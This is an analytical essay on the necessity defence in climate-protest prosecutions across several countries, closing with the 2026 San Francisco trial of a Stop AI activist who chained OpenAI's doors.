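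Common Dreams (2016) reported that the judge called the defendants "part of the solution to the problem of climate change" but said that precedent bound him. *Oil Train Blockade Activists Declare Win Despite Trespass Convictions* (Ahearn, 2016) reported that the jury convicted them of trespass but not of obstructing the train. According to Seattle Weekly, the defendants received suspended jail sentences, and all but one had to pay a $200 fine. The newspaper also relayed an account of a juror saying that they would definitely have acquitted if the judge had allowed the defence.

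One of the five, Michael Lapointe, told Seattle Weekly that the law leaves out "the time factor". This is a better objection than Mazza's, because a lawful campaign that would succeed in thirty years is not much of an alternative if the damage will be irreversible in ten. But Lapointe would still have had to show that blocking trains was likely to bring change any sooner. In a later case about blocked trains, Washington's Supreme Court gave protesters more room to argue that lawful means are futile.

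### Canada, where the defence is an excuse

The leading Canadian case on necessity, *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), involved drug smugglers. Their ship was carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska when it broke down in bad weather and ran aground on the Canadian coast. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing marijuana, and a jury accepted their plea of necessity. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether the smugglers had a reasonable legal alternative.

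Justice Dickson, writing for the majority in *Perka v The Queen*, treated necessity as an excuse. The act is wrong, but punishing it would be unjust because the person realistically had no choice. His example was a lost climber about to freeze to death who breaks into a mountain cabin. The climber chooses to break in, but "normal human instincts" force the choice on him. Canadian courts call this *moral involuntariness*. A defendant has to show an imminent peril, the absence of any reasonable legal alternative, and proportionality between the harm he caused and the harm he avoided.

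People who plan a protest can hardly claim that an emergency left them no choice. In 2018 demonstrators broke court orders protecting the construction of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline in British Columbia. Two of them wanted to plead necessity and call climate experts as witnesses. The trial court refused because they had not shown that climate change posed an imminent threat. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Trans Mountain Pipeline ULC v. Mivasair*, the province's Court of Appeal added in December 2020 that they could have campaigned, protested outside the area the orders covered, sued, or used the political process.

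In 2021 and 2022, Howard Breen and Melanie Murray joined protests on Vancouver Island against old-growth logging and natural gas extraction. Both blocked roads, and Breen also faced charges over protests at an airport, a port and a bank. At their trial in Nanaimo, Judge Ronald Lamperson became the first Canadian judge to let climate activists call experts in support of the necessity defence, according to *Two Environmental Activists Convicted for Civil Disobedience* (Fairley, 2024). Lamperson convicted them in May 2024.

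Lamperson said he had "no doubt" that climate change was an existential threat to life in Canada and everywhere else. CTV News' *Judge rejects 'necessity defence' from B.C. climate activists charged in disruptive protests* reported that he also accepted that the peril was on the verge of happening, and that catastrophes were virtually certain unless people acted soon. This closely matches the wording of the Supreme Court of Canada's 2001 definition of an imminent peril. He still found this part of the test unmet, because he thought the danger had not put the defendants under so much immediate pressure that they could no longer act freely. The worst could still be avoided if governments, businesses and individuals acted urgently, and the pair had chosen where, when and how to protest.

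The defence also failed on the question of legal alternatives. The defendants said that in their experience lawful demonstrations had not brought change, and Lamperson replied that it was unclear whether the illegal ones had either. Nanaimo News Now's *Environmental activists will be sentenced for roles in Nanaimo Hwy. blockades* quoted him as saying that the survival of life on earth did not depend on what the defendants did, legal or not. His reasoning also answers those who would justify such acts by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss.

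The prosecution sought six months in jail for Breen. Fairley reported that Lamperson gave him about nine months of house arrest followed by probation, and gave Murray a suspended sentence and a year's probation.

Some Canadian lawyers think the Supreme Court's 1984 approach to necessity was mistaken. Berger (2002), in *A Choice Among Values*, rejects moral involuntariness and argues that necessity should be a justification, available to people who were not morally to blame. On that approach, Breen and Murray's careful deliberation would not count against them, because people who claim to have done the right thing ought to have thought about it. They would still have had to show that lawful means were inadequate and that blocking a road did some good, and Lamperson's findings suggest that they would have struggled with both.

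Planning also counted against the defendant in *People v. Hsiung*, an animal-rights case that the California Court of Appeal decided on 30 April 2026. California's version of the defence requires an emergency, and someone who organised an action well in advance will find it hard to claim he was responding to one. Planning doesn't always rule out necessity. Robinson's captive, whose last chance to fight back comes at the third breakfast, should plan for it. But he has nobody to turn to while he waits, whereas someone with time to organise a protest usually also has time to try something lawful.

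### England, where protesters must use the democratic process

English judges have gone further than the Ninth Circuit by refusing the defence to people who were trying to stop a particular event from harming particular people.

Fifteen activists entered Stansted airport to stop a charter flight that was about to deport people from Britain. They said they feared that some of the passengers, including people they knew, would be killed or seriously injured. The trial judge would not let the jury consider necessity, holding that it was not for jurors to decide whether government policy was lawful. The jury convicted all fifteen of intentionally disrupting an aerodrome, an offence that requires proof of likely danger to safety. In *Thacker and ors* (2021), the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions because the evidence showed only slight risks, but it agreed with the trial judge that the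 jury should not consider necessity.

The necessity defence in English law has three requirements, which the Court of Appeal took from an earlier case about separating conjoined twins. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, the defendant must do no more than is reasonably necessary, and the harm he does must not be disproportionate to the harm he avoids. The activists' lawyer argued that the activists had produced enough evidence for the defence to go to a jury.

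The court relied instead on *R v Jones* (2006), about people who had damaged military bases to oppose the Iraq war. Lord Hoffmann said that citizens who fear that somebody is breaking the law should normally call the police. In a "functioning state", he said, people take legal disputes to the courts and disagreements about policy to the democratic process. A protester's fear cannot justify a crime, however honest or reasonable it is, and the judge should not leave the question to the jury. *Jones* concerned a statute that allows reasonable force to prevent crime, but the Court of Appeal held that Lord Hoffmann's reasoning also covers necessity.

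In *Schoon*, blocking the delivery of a carcinogen counted as direct civil disobedience because it would prevent a specific harm. The Stansted activists were also trying to prevent a specific harm, and they said the passengers could not wait for an election. The best argument against the activists is probably that a lawyer might have gone to court for the passengers that evening. But whether a court could have acted in time is a question of fact that a jury might have answered.

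Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty, in *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15*, argue that the ruling in effect bars necessity in all direct-action cases. They also describe what they call "Hoffmann's Bargain", under which non-violent protesters who act proportionately can expect the state to treat them with restraint but cannot plead necessity. They criticise the judges for treating the activists' political motives as more important than their wish to prevent death or injury. In *Valderrama-Vega*, an earlier English case on duress, the court accepted that a defendant may have several motives as long as one of them is to avoid death or serious injury.

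English climate protesters, unable to rely on necessity, have looked for other defences. In July and August 2020, members of a group called Beyond Politics threw pink paint at the offices of four charities, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and then targeted the headquarters of four political parties. Repairs cost about £36,500 in total. In *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law No. 1 of 2023* (2024), the Court of Appeal recorded that the trial judge rejected necessity, duress and defence of others before the jury had heard anything, because there was no evidence for them. He also rejected a statutory defence for people who damage property to protect other property they believe needs immediate protection.

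The judge did leave the jury one defence. English law does not punish someone for damaging property if they honestly believed that the owner would have consented had the owner known of the damage "and its circumstances". A defendant identified only as C said that the people in charge would have consented if they had understood how serious climate change was. She added that some of the charities' own staff knew they were failing. The jury acquitted her. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law, which it could do without affecting the acquittal.

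The court held that the circumstances of the damage include the fact that it was part of a protest against climate change, according to Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers represented C. They do not include the protester's political or philosophical beliefs, or the "merits, urgency or importance" of the cause, in the words of the judgment quoted in The Critic's *Criminal damage remains criminal* (2024). The consent defence survives in a narrower form, according to Jegatheeswaran's *Climate protests and juries* (2024). But a defendant can no longer use it to present evidence about the state of the climate to a jury.

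English courts have taken a similar approach to self-defence. In a case about an airport protest by the British climate group Just Stop Oil, the judge withdrew self-defence from the jury because there was no immediate threat.

### The judges' reasons and the replies to them

The most serious reason for refusing the defence concerns democracy. Legislators are elected to weigh harms, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. If people who lose a political argument may break the law and ask a jury to reconsider the question, their opponents can do the same when they lose. In the Ninth Circuit's view, a protester who pleads necessity wants her own ranking of values to override the one that elected representatives chose.

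A protester could answer that people not yet born have no vote, and that the companies she opposes have far more influence than she does. The judges in *Schoon* noted that nobody had systematically kept the Tucson protesters out of politics, so they may have thought that exclusion would make a difference. She could also say that an acquittal would not change any policy. The oil trains would have kept running even if the jury had acquitted the Delta 5 of everything. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee testified in Nanaimo that civil disobedience strengthens the rule of law, and Lamperson accepted parts of her *Expert Report* (Brownlee 2023) as evidence. Her claim is a good reason to admire protesters, and perhaps to sentence them lightly. It is a weaker reason to acquit them, since much of the moral force of civil disobedience comes from people's willingness to accept the punishment.

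Judges also have to apply the same rule to causes they dislike. The Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier case about a trespass at an air force base, in which the judges worried that the defence would "force the courts to choose among causes". If one jury acquits people who block oil trains, another will have to hear from people who block a wind farm's construction because they sincerely believe it will ruin their region. Similarly, Law & Religion UK's *Criminal damage and conscience* notes that the English ruling on consent also covers people who deface statues of historical figures they object to.

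The obvious reply is that necessity depends on evidence as well as sincerity. Lamperson accepted the danger of climate change because the science was widely accepted, and he could have rejected the claims of the wind farm's opponents for lack of evidence, which would be a good reason to treat the two groups differently. This reply helps climate protesters much more than people who fear something that experts still dispute. A judge who hears a forecast of AI catastrophe would have to decide which experts to believe.

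A criminal trial is also a poor place to decide energy or defence policy. The only parties are the prosecution and the defendant, so nobody speaks for the other people a policy affects. Jurors in most criminal trials give no reasons for their verdict, and another jury can reach the opposite one. DeChristopher's trial judge refused to turn the case into "a vast exploration of oil and gas lease policy". The Ninth Circuit said that trial judges wasted time on claims that were bound to fail, and that the mere possibility of the defence encouraged protesters to take risks they would regret. It also suspected that protesters really wanted publicity. Murray's statement at her sentencing gives that suspicion some support, because she told Lamperson she regretted not acting boldly enough to persuade him and others to join them.

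But courts have held such trials without much difficulty. Judge Howard heard the Delta 5's experts in three days, and Lamperson wrote a reasoned judgment on the evidence from Nanaimo. Jurors decide difficult scientific questions in other criminal cases, and here they would have had to decide whether the defendants had a reasonable alternative, not what energy policy should be. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that some American commentators accuse judges of raising the usually low threshold for putting a defence to a jury just to keep this one out.

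These replies weaken the case for a blanket ban more than they weaken the verdicts. A judge who examined the evidence in each case, as Fernandez preferred, would still have refused the defence, because DeChristopher could have joined a lawsuit, and Breen and Murray could not show that their blockades would achieve anything. The Stansted activists might have done better, because they were trying to stop one flight that night for the sake of people on board.

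## Climate cases in which necessity succeeded or reached a jury

Courts in Washington State have come closest to the approach Judge Fernandez preferred in *Schoon*, in which judges look at each protester's evidence before deciding whether a jury may consider necessity. Two protests in the autumn of 2016 led to contradictory appeal rulings, and in 2021 the state's Supreme Court settled the matter in the protesters' favour. Its ruling is the best legal authority for the permissive view, although no jury reached a verdict on necessity in either protester's case.

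### A closed valve

On 11 October 2016, activists from the group Climate Direct Action tried to shut five pipelines that carry tar sands crude oil from Canada into four American states, as MPR News' *Minnesota judge allows necessity defense in pipeline case* (2017) reported. Kenneth Ward targeted the pipeline in Washington. Somebody phoned its operator, Kinder Morgan, to warn that a valve would close within fifteen minutes. Ward then cut a padlock, closed the valve and put sunflowers on it.

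He admitted all this, so necessity was his only defence, but the trial judge excluded every witness and document that supported it. The first jury still could not agree on a verdict. A second jury convicted him of burglary but could not agree on the sabotage charge.

Washington's Court of Appeals overturned Kenneth Ward's conviction. In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward*, Judge Mann (2019) wrote that a defendant claiming necessity must prove that he reasonably believed the crime was necessary to avoid or minimise a harm, that this harm was greater than the harm of breaking the law, that he had not brought about the threat himself, and that he had no reasonable legal alternative. This test is more favourable to protesters than the federal one because it does not separately require that the harm be imminent, or that the crime avert it directly. At trial, the defendant must prove all four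 points on the balance of probabilities. To put the defence to a jury, however, he needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept it, and a judge deciding whether he has enough must treat his evidence as true.

Ward offered eight expert witnesses, including the climate scientist James Hansen, and evidence of his more than forty years in environmental campaigns, most of which had failed. Prosecutors replied that he had only inconvenienced Kinder Morgan's employees for a while. The judges answered that a defendant need only show that he broke the law in an attempt to reduce the harm, not that he reduced it. Whether Ward's belief was reasonable was a question for the jury.

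The judges in Ward's appeal took the test for legal alternatives from *State v. Parker*, about a man with a previous conviction who carried a gun because the people who had shot him were still free. Parker lost because he had never gone to the police. Under the test, a defendant has to show that he tried the lawful alternative, that he had no time to try it, or that a history of futile attempts had shown it to be useless. Ward could point to attempts, but he had also testified that there were legal steps left and that he was still taking them, though they were not enough by themselves. Judge Howard had refused the Delta 5 the defence on much the same testimony. Mann called the question of legal alternatives the closest in the case and read Ward's answer as a complaint that lawful means did not work.

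Prosecutors also suspected that Ward wanted *jury nullification*, in which jurors acquit someone they believe to be guilty because they think a conviction would be unjust. American jurors can do this because courts will not inquire into their deliberations, but no defendant has a right to it, and a judge may exclude evidence meant only to encourage it. Mann accepted that Ward's evidence would have served only that purpose if closing the valve had been purely symbolic. She also accepted that it would have been symbolic as a protest against global warming as a whole, because its effect on the climate was "so infinitesimal". But Ward had also said that tar sands oil was an unusually potent cause of warming and that he wanted to keep it out of the country. The judges held that the act was more than symbolic because closing the valve briefly kept the oil out.

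That reasoning lets a defendant use two different harms. Ward needed a small one, the oil in that pipeline, to show that his act did something, but his evidence about the lesser evil concerned a much larger one, the effects of climate change. If the act was practical only in relation to the oil he held up, the jury ought to compare the broken padlock with the damage that oil would have done, and some of it probably reached the refineries later anyway. He might still have won on that comparison, since a padlock is cheap, but the threat to civilisation would not have counted.

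The state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so Ward was entitled to a new trial. The Associated Press (2020) reported that he instead pleaded guilty to misdemeanour trespass in December 2020. He had already served his original sentence of two days in jail and thirty days of community service, and the judge imposed no further sentence.

### A minister on the railway line

George Taylor was a 76-year-old retired Presbyterian minister. On 29 September 2016 he and other members of Veterans for Peace stood on the main railway line in Spokane to protest against coal and oil trains. He was worried about climate change, and also about a derailment: some 130 trains a day passed through the city, and his granddaughter's high school stood beside the tracks. He refused to leave, and police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train, both misdemeanours.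 His fellow defendants all accepted plea deals, a few of them because they feared that the railway company, BNSF, would sue, according to McCordick, in *How Far Would You Go to Stop Climate Change?*

Judge Debra Hayes held a hearing on whether Taylor could argue necessity. A climate scientist, Steven Running, testified that a stable global society would not survive the warming that current emissions would cause by 2100. A specialist on hazardous cargo said that derailed trains spilled crude oil almost monthly in the United States. Tom Hastings, who studies civil resistance, testified that non-violent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, which helped Taylor but would count against anyone who offered the same defence for violence. Hayes allowed the defence. According to the summary in Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Taylor*, she found, among other things, that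 Taylor *believed* he had exhausted all legal alternatives.

A higher trial court reversed her decision, and in June 2020 a different division of the Court of Appeals from the one in Ward's case upheld the reversal two to one. Judge Lawrence-Berrey (2020), in *State v. Spokane County Dist. Court*, wrote that "there are always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws", such as protesting on public land, educating people and petitioning officials. He held that these alternatives remain reasonable even if they fail, and that Taylor had not faced a sudden choice between evils because he had planned the protest and knew it was illegal. In the majority's view, telling jurors that they could acquit him would amount to promoting nullification. In support, Lawrence-Berrey cited the Supreme Court of Montana, which had just refused the defence to Leonard Higgins, who closed the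 Montana valve on the same day that Ward closed his.

Judge Fearing's dissent contains most of the arguments for the permissive side. He began by declining to take any position on climate change or on whether Taylor should go free. His central point was that the majority's rule would abolish the necessity defense altogether. It would deny the defense to a man with a criminal record who illegally possesses a gun after seizing it from his attacker, because he too could have asked the legislature in advance for an exemption.

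Fearing then asked what Taylor's lobbying had achieved. Taylor's congresswoman had not replied to him. He had also worked on a city ballot measure that would have fined the owners of uncovered coal wagons and untreated oil wagons $261 each. Opponents of the measure, funded mostly by BNSF, raised $264,000, while Taylor's side raised $7,000. Voters rejected it. Fearing thought judges were the last people who should decide whether breaking the law was reasonable in such circumstances, because they owe their positions to the existing order. He admitted that the appeal had at first irritated him.

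The ballot measure is weaker evidence than Fearing made it. Spokane voted in November 2017, more than a year after Taylor stood on the tracks, so the defeat cannot show that he had run out of lawful means in 2016. Fearing used hindsight in Taylor's favour, as other judges had used it against DeChristopher. Losing a vote also differs from having letters ignored by officials, because the voters have answered the question. Fearing attributed the defeat to money, perhaps rightly, but almost everyone who loses a vote can find something unfair in the campaign.

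Fearing was more persuasive when he argued from history. He said the majority's rule would have denied the defence to people who sat at segregated lunch counters, because trespass laws were constitutional, and to people who sheltered fugitive slaves, because they could have petitioned Congress to repeal the Fugitive Slave Act. He also told liberals not to celebrate his position. Conservatives were defying pandemic restrictions when he wrote in the spring of 2020, and he accepted that they would have the same right to argue necessity. The Ninth Circuit feared having to choose among causes, but Fearing would leave that choice to juries.

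### The Washington Supreme Court's test

In July 2021 Washington's Supreme Court reversed the appeal ruling. Justice Owens (2021), in *State of Washington ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*, called the appeal court majority's reading of the defence "untenable". A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm has broken a constitutionally valid trespass law, but nobody would refuse him the defence because he could have lobbied earlier for a snowstorm exception. Owens held that, although an alternative always exists in the abstract, it must be effective to count as reasonable.

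Whether a legal alternative would be effective depends on the facts. A phone call to the police was an adequate alternative in one earlier case, but in another there might be no time to make one. Owens therefore adopted the test from *Parker*, under which a defendant can get the question to a jury by offering evidence that he tried the alternative, had no time to try it, or had a history of futile attempts with it. Taylor had written to both of his senators and his representative, delivered petitions, pressed the city council for safer oil wagons, testified on railway issues and worked on the ballot measure. That was enough to send the question to a jury, which could still have decided it against him.

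The court also found enough evidence on the defence's other requirements. Owens relied heavily on how limited Taylor's protest was. Taylor chose a time when no trains were due, told BNSF about the protest, damaged nothing and stopped the train yard for 45 minutes. No justice argued for refusing him the defence, and the one partial dissent concerned his right to replace a judge.

The ruling corrects a fault in *Schoon*, which counted lobbying as an alternative however hopeless it was. Its own fault is that Owens required lawful means to be effective without requiring the same of the crime, since a defendant need only have been *trying* to avoid or minimise the harm. A protester can therefore argue necessity because letters failed, without evidence that a blockade works any better. He would still have to persuade jurors that his belief in the blockade was reasonable, and a prosecutor could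 tell them, as Lamperson told the defendants in Nanaimo, that illegal protests had not visibly brought change either.

At the hearing, Chief Justice González asked Taylor's lawyer whether the defence would still be available to somebody who blew up a railway bridge instead of standing on the track. The lawyer replied that the case was only about Taylor's right to put his facts before a Spokane jury, McCordick reported. The question deserves a better answer, because the test for legal alternatives looks only at what the defendant tried beforehand, and a bomber may have written as many letters as Taylor. Under Washington's rules, any limit would have to come from the comparison of harms and the reasonableness of the bomber's belief, and the comparison of harms would do little to limit the defence if he says that civilisation is at stake.

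In November, before Taylor's trial that December, prosecutors permanently dropped the charges at BNSF's request. In a sermon the following February, Taylor compared fossil fuel infrastructure to a time bomb in someone's home and called for people to start destroying it, which goes well beyond anything the court had approved.

The ruling binds only courts in Washington. Protesters who had blocked a coal train in New England cited it to a New Hampshire judge in September 2021, but he barred the necessity defence. Four of the five were later found guilty of trespass.

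### Three American cases that came to trial

Emily Johnston and Annette Klapstein, a retired lawyer, cut the chains at a pipeline valve site in rural Minnesota on the day Ward closed his valve. Ben Joldersma phoned Enbridge, which shut the pipeline down remotely, and Steven Liptay filmed. All four faced felony charges, including criminal damage or conspiracy to commit it. Minnesota's necessity defense is much stricter than Washington's and requires an imminent harm and a direct causal connection between the crime and preventing the harm. Judge Robert Tiffany nevertheless ruled in October 2017 that the four could present evidence of necessity, but warned that the standard was high.

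Prosecutors appealed and lost. In *State of Minnesota vs. Annette Marie Klapstein*, Judge Halbrooks (2018) held that they had not shown that the order would seriously damage their case, because nobody yet knew what evidence Tiffany would admit. She expressly left open whether necessity applied. Only Judge Connolly, dissenting, addressed that question, and he thought the defendants failed on every element. In his view, they had chosen crime as "their idea of a more effective resort", not as a last one. He also reasoned that the pipeline was operating legally, and that Minnesota courts had already refused to treat a legal practice as a harm in a case about people trespassing to stop abortions. Finally, the defendants had conceded that they expected to help by raising awareness, which meant that preventing the harm depended on other people acting.

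The defendants had prepared what one of their lawyers called the dream necessity defence. MPR News' *Surprise acquittal in Enbridge pipeline protesters' case* (2018) reported that Tiffany barred expert testimony for the defence in the week before the trial, but Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Klapstein* records only a limit of five experts, who had to appear in person. When the prosecution finished its case in October 2018, Tiffany acquitted the three remaining defendants because there was not enough evidence that they had damaged the pipeline. Their lawyers said in the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Victory for Valve Turners in Minnesota!* (2018) that the acquittal had nothing to do with necessity. Klapstein was pleased but also disappointed, because she had wanted to tell the jury her story. The jury might not have been receptive, since many potential jurors doubted that people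 were changing the climate and one called the idea a farce.

A Boston judge heard protesters argue necessity before clearing them. Police made 198 arrests between October 2015 and September 2016 during a campaign against a gas pipeline in the city's West Roxbury neighbourhood, according to the Climate Disobedience Center (2018), which supported the protesters. Some had climbed into the pipeline trench. Thirteen of them were ready for a criminal trial in March 2018 when the prosecutor reduced the charges to civil infractions, the equivalent of a parking ticket. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll then gave each of them two minutes to explain their actions, as Sierra Club's *The Climate Made Me Do It* describes, and found all thirteen "not responsible".

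The Climate Litigation Database lists *Massachusetts v. West Roxbury Protesters* as an acquittal on grounds of necessity, but its source is the campaigners' announcement. The Independent reported only that the protesters said a judge had cleared them after hearing the argument. Thirteen two-minute statements are not much of a test of the defense's four elements, and reducing the charges meant that no jury would hear the case. Something similar had happened earlier, after Ward and another activist used a lobster boat to block a coal shipment in Massachusetts. The district attorney dropped the conspiracy charges that would have led to a jury trial, according to a D.C. Bar overview.

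In Portland, Oregon, prosecutors charged activists with misdemeanour trespass for building a garden on the railway tracks to a Zenith Energy oil terminal and sitting down in it. The judge let the jury consider necessity, and in February 2020 five of the six jurors voted to acquit. The sixth held out, so the judge declared a mistrial, and prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks later.

One of the five, Chris Forns, told Willamette Week (*Multnomah County Drops Charges Against Climate Activists Who Blocked Portland Railroad Tracks*, 2020) that he had made up his mind as soon as deliberations began, because the prosecution had not done enough to show that the defence did not apply. He evidently expected the prosecutors to disprove necessity. In Washington, the protesters would have had to prove it, and a juror who thought the evidence evenly balanced would have had to convict. The Portland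 vote is still the best sign that ordinary jurors may accept the argument when a judge lets them, though it came from five people in a city with a strong environmental movement and was not a verdict.

McCordick counted more than a hundred American climate protesters who had tried to use the necessity defence since 2009, in over thirty cases. By 2022 no jury had fully acquitted any of them on that ground.

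### European acquittals

The most famous acquittal of climate protesters came from an English jury, but the defence was not necessity. In October 2007, Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station in Kent, and painted the prime minister's first name on it. Prosecutors charged six people with criminal damage and put the cost at about £30,000. The six relied on the statutory defence of protecting other property, which the judge in the pink paint case later kept from a jury. Hansen, who later travelled to Minnesota for the valve turners, testified about the effects of the station's emissions. The jury acquitted all six in September 2008.

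The defence depends largely on what the defendants honestly believed, so the jurors did not have to find that the danger was imminent or that the defendants had no lawful means left. The jurors gave no reasons, so they may have applied the statute exactly or been influenced by liking the defendants.

Judges in Switzerland and Germany accepted necessity defences, but higher courts overturned their rulings. In November 2018, activists dressed to mock Roger Federer's sponsorship deal with Credit Suisse played tennis inside the bank's Lausanne branch to protest against its fossil fuel investments. In January 2020 a local judge acquitted twelve of them of trespass, accepting that climate change was an imminent danger and that the protest was a necessary and proportionate response. The cantonal appeal court convicted them that September. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld the trespass convictions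 in 2021, holding that the danger was not imminent in the sense required by the criminal code.

In Flensburg, in northern Germany, an activist occupied a tree in a small wood to stop developers from clearing it for a hotel. The local court acquitted him of trespass in November 2022 under section 34, the justifying emergency rule that Steinhoff applies to distant threats. The regional appeal court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal in August 2023. His act was more direct than the tennis match, since the tree would stay up as long as he sat in it. But saving one small wood as a way of protecting the climate has the same difficulty that Mann noticed in Ward's case.

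Prosecutors in Switzerland and Germany can appeal against an acquittal, but in England they cannot overturn a jury's acquittal merely because the jurors applied the law too generously. The survival of the English verdict therefore does not show that the jurors had the better argument.

Two English trials in 2025 show how much can depend on what a judge allows jurors to consider. Just Stop Oil supporters were charged with causing a public nuisance after they climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and forced the police to stop traffic. A reasonable excuse is a statutory defence to that charge. One court let the jurors decide whether the protesters had such an excuse, and they acquitted, while another did not, and that jury convicted. A reasonable excuse is a looser idea than necessity, and a juror can accept one without believing that the protest would reduce emissions or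 that nothing else would have.

### Being heard, being right and being liked

| Act | Was necessity heard? | Result | What happened on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward closed an oil pipeline valve in Washington State (2016) | No, at either trial | One hung jury, then a burglary conviction | Conviction reversed in 2019; he later pleaded guilty to trespass |
| Taylor stood on a railway line in Spokane (2016) | Allowed, but no trial took place | Charges dropped in 2021 | Two courts refused him the defence; the state Supreme Court restored it |
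| Valve turners cut chains at a Minnesota pipeline site (2016) | Allowed, but the trial ended first | Acquitted in 2018 for lack of evidence of damage | Prosecutors' pre-trial appeal dismissed |
| Protesters obstructed a gas pipeline in West Roxbury (2015–16) | Yes, briefly, by a judge | Not responsible for a civil infraction (2018) | None reported |
| Activists built a garden on the tracks to Portland's Zenith terminal | Yes, by a jury | Five to one for acquittal; charges dropped (2020) | None |
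| Greenpeace activists painted Kingsnorth's chimney (2007) | No; the jury considered protection of property | Acquitted in 2008 | None |
| Activists played tennis in a Lausanne bank (2018) | Yes, by a judge | Acquitted in 2020 | Reversed in 2020; convictions upheld in 2021 |
| An activist occupied a tree in Flensburg | Yes, by a judge | Acquitted in 2022 | Reversed in 2023 |
| Just Stop Oil supporters climbed M25 gantries | No; one jury considered reasonable excuse | One jury acquitted, another convicted (2025) | The acquittals are final |

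A defendant who wins the right to argue necessity has shown only that a reasonable juror could accept the defence on evidence that the judges assumed to be true. Ward and Taylor won no more than this, though campaigners often count all the favourable results as victories for the necessity defence. A court can find that an act was necessary only after a judge or jury has weighed both sides' evidence. The judges in Lausanne and Flensburg did so and accepted the defence, but higher courts disagreed. West Roxbury is the only case in the table in which a court may have accepted necessity and no higher court reversed it, and by then the defendants faced only the equivalent of a parking ticket.

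Sympathetic jurors may acquit because they admire the defendants, distrust an oil company or think a prison sentence would be absurd. Some will sincerely believe they are applying the law. Ward's first jury deadlocked even though it had heard nothing about necessity, which suggests that sympathy can sway jurors considerably without any legal defence. Sympathy is a poor guide to whether an act was right, since a jury that shares a defendant's politics may be just as lenient towards someone blocking an abortion clinic.

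The defendants' conduct in these cases also made them easy to sympathise with. Nobody attacked anyone, and the worst damage was to chains, padlocks and a painted chimney. The defendants acted under their own names and in most cases waited for the police, and several had warned the company first. Enbridge called the Minnesota defendants reckless, but they had an engineer ready to testify about their safety precautions. The M25 protests disrupted strangers the most, delaying thousands of drivers.

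Their evidence was about harm that had already begun. Running told Judge Hayes that Washington's mountain snow was melting two weeks earlier than in 1950. In June 2016, less than four months before Taylor's protest, an oil train that had passed through Spokane hours earlier derailed and caught fire at Mosier, Oregon, spilling 42,000 gallons. Fearing cited *People v. Gray*, a New York case about demonstrators who wanted to keep cars out of a lane on the Queensboro Bridge. The judge in that case found the harm of air pollution imminent because it happened every day. Judges who thought this way could treat future damage as a continuation of harm that scientists were already measuring, so they did not have to decide how far in the future a harm could be and still justify a defendant's actions.

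## AI protesters in court

Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years, went to jail in August 2026. She is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She says she learned from presentations on AI that every human life was at stake. Her fear rested on forecasts about machines that nobody had yet built, so she could not show a judge harm already under way, such as melting snow.

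### The blockade and the trial

Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area. It describes itself as non-violent and wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything, as KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) reported. Members blocked OpenAI's doors and a road outside one of its offices in September and October 2024. Stop AI announced that two of them, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, would stand trial for this in January 2025 and plead necessity, on the grounds that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

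On Saturday, 22 February 2025, the group went to OpenAI's headquarters, where the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Reichstadter declared that the protesters had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives and locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. Kaufmyn sat down in front of the door with the others. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

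Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner with misdemeanours. The three admitted preventing business operations at OpenAI and said they wanted a trial to publicise the danger. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was onstage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed it in December after Altman's lawyers asked it to.

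By then the group of defendants was breaking up. Kirchner missed a hearing in November, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He also left Stop AI. In December police arrested Reichstadter for allegedly violating a court order by returning to OpenAI's premises. Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported. On the opening day her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, still planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn hoped to subpoena Altman again. She guessed that the trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence and less if not.

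The San Francisco District Attorney announced her conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury had found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail and began serving them on 14 August. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) estimated that she would serve about a week.

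Published accounts do not make clear whether the judge let the jury consider necessity, or the grounds for that decision. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention the defence. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), summarised the verdict by saying that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. This suggests that the jurors weighed the defence and rejected it, but a journalist could write the same sentence about jurors who were never allowed to consider it. If they did consider it, hers is the first known case in which a jury rejected a plea of necessity based on AI extinction. If they did not, the verdict shows only that she sat in front of the door and refused to move.

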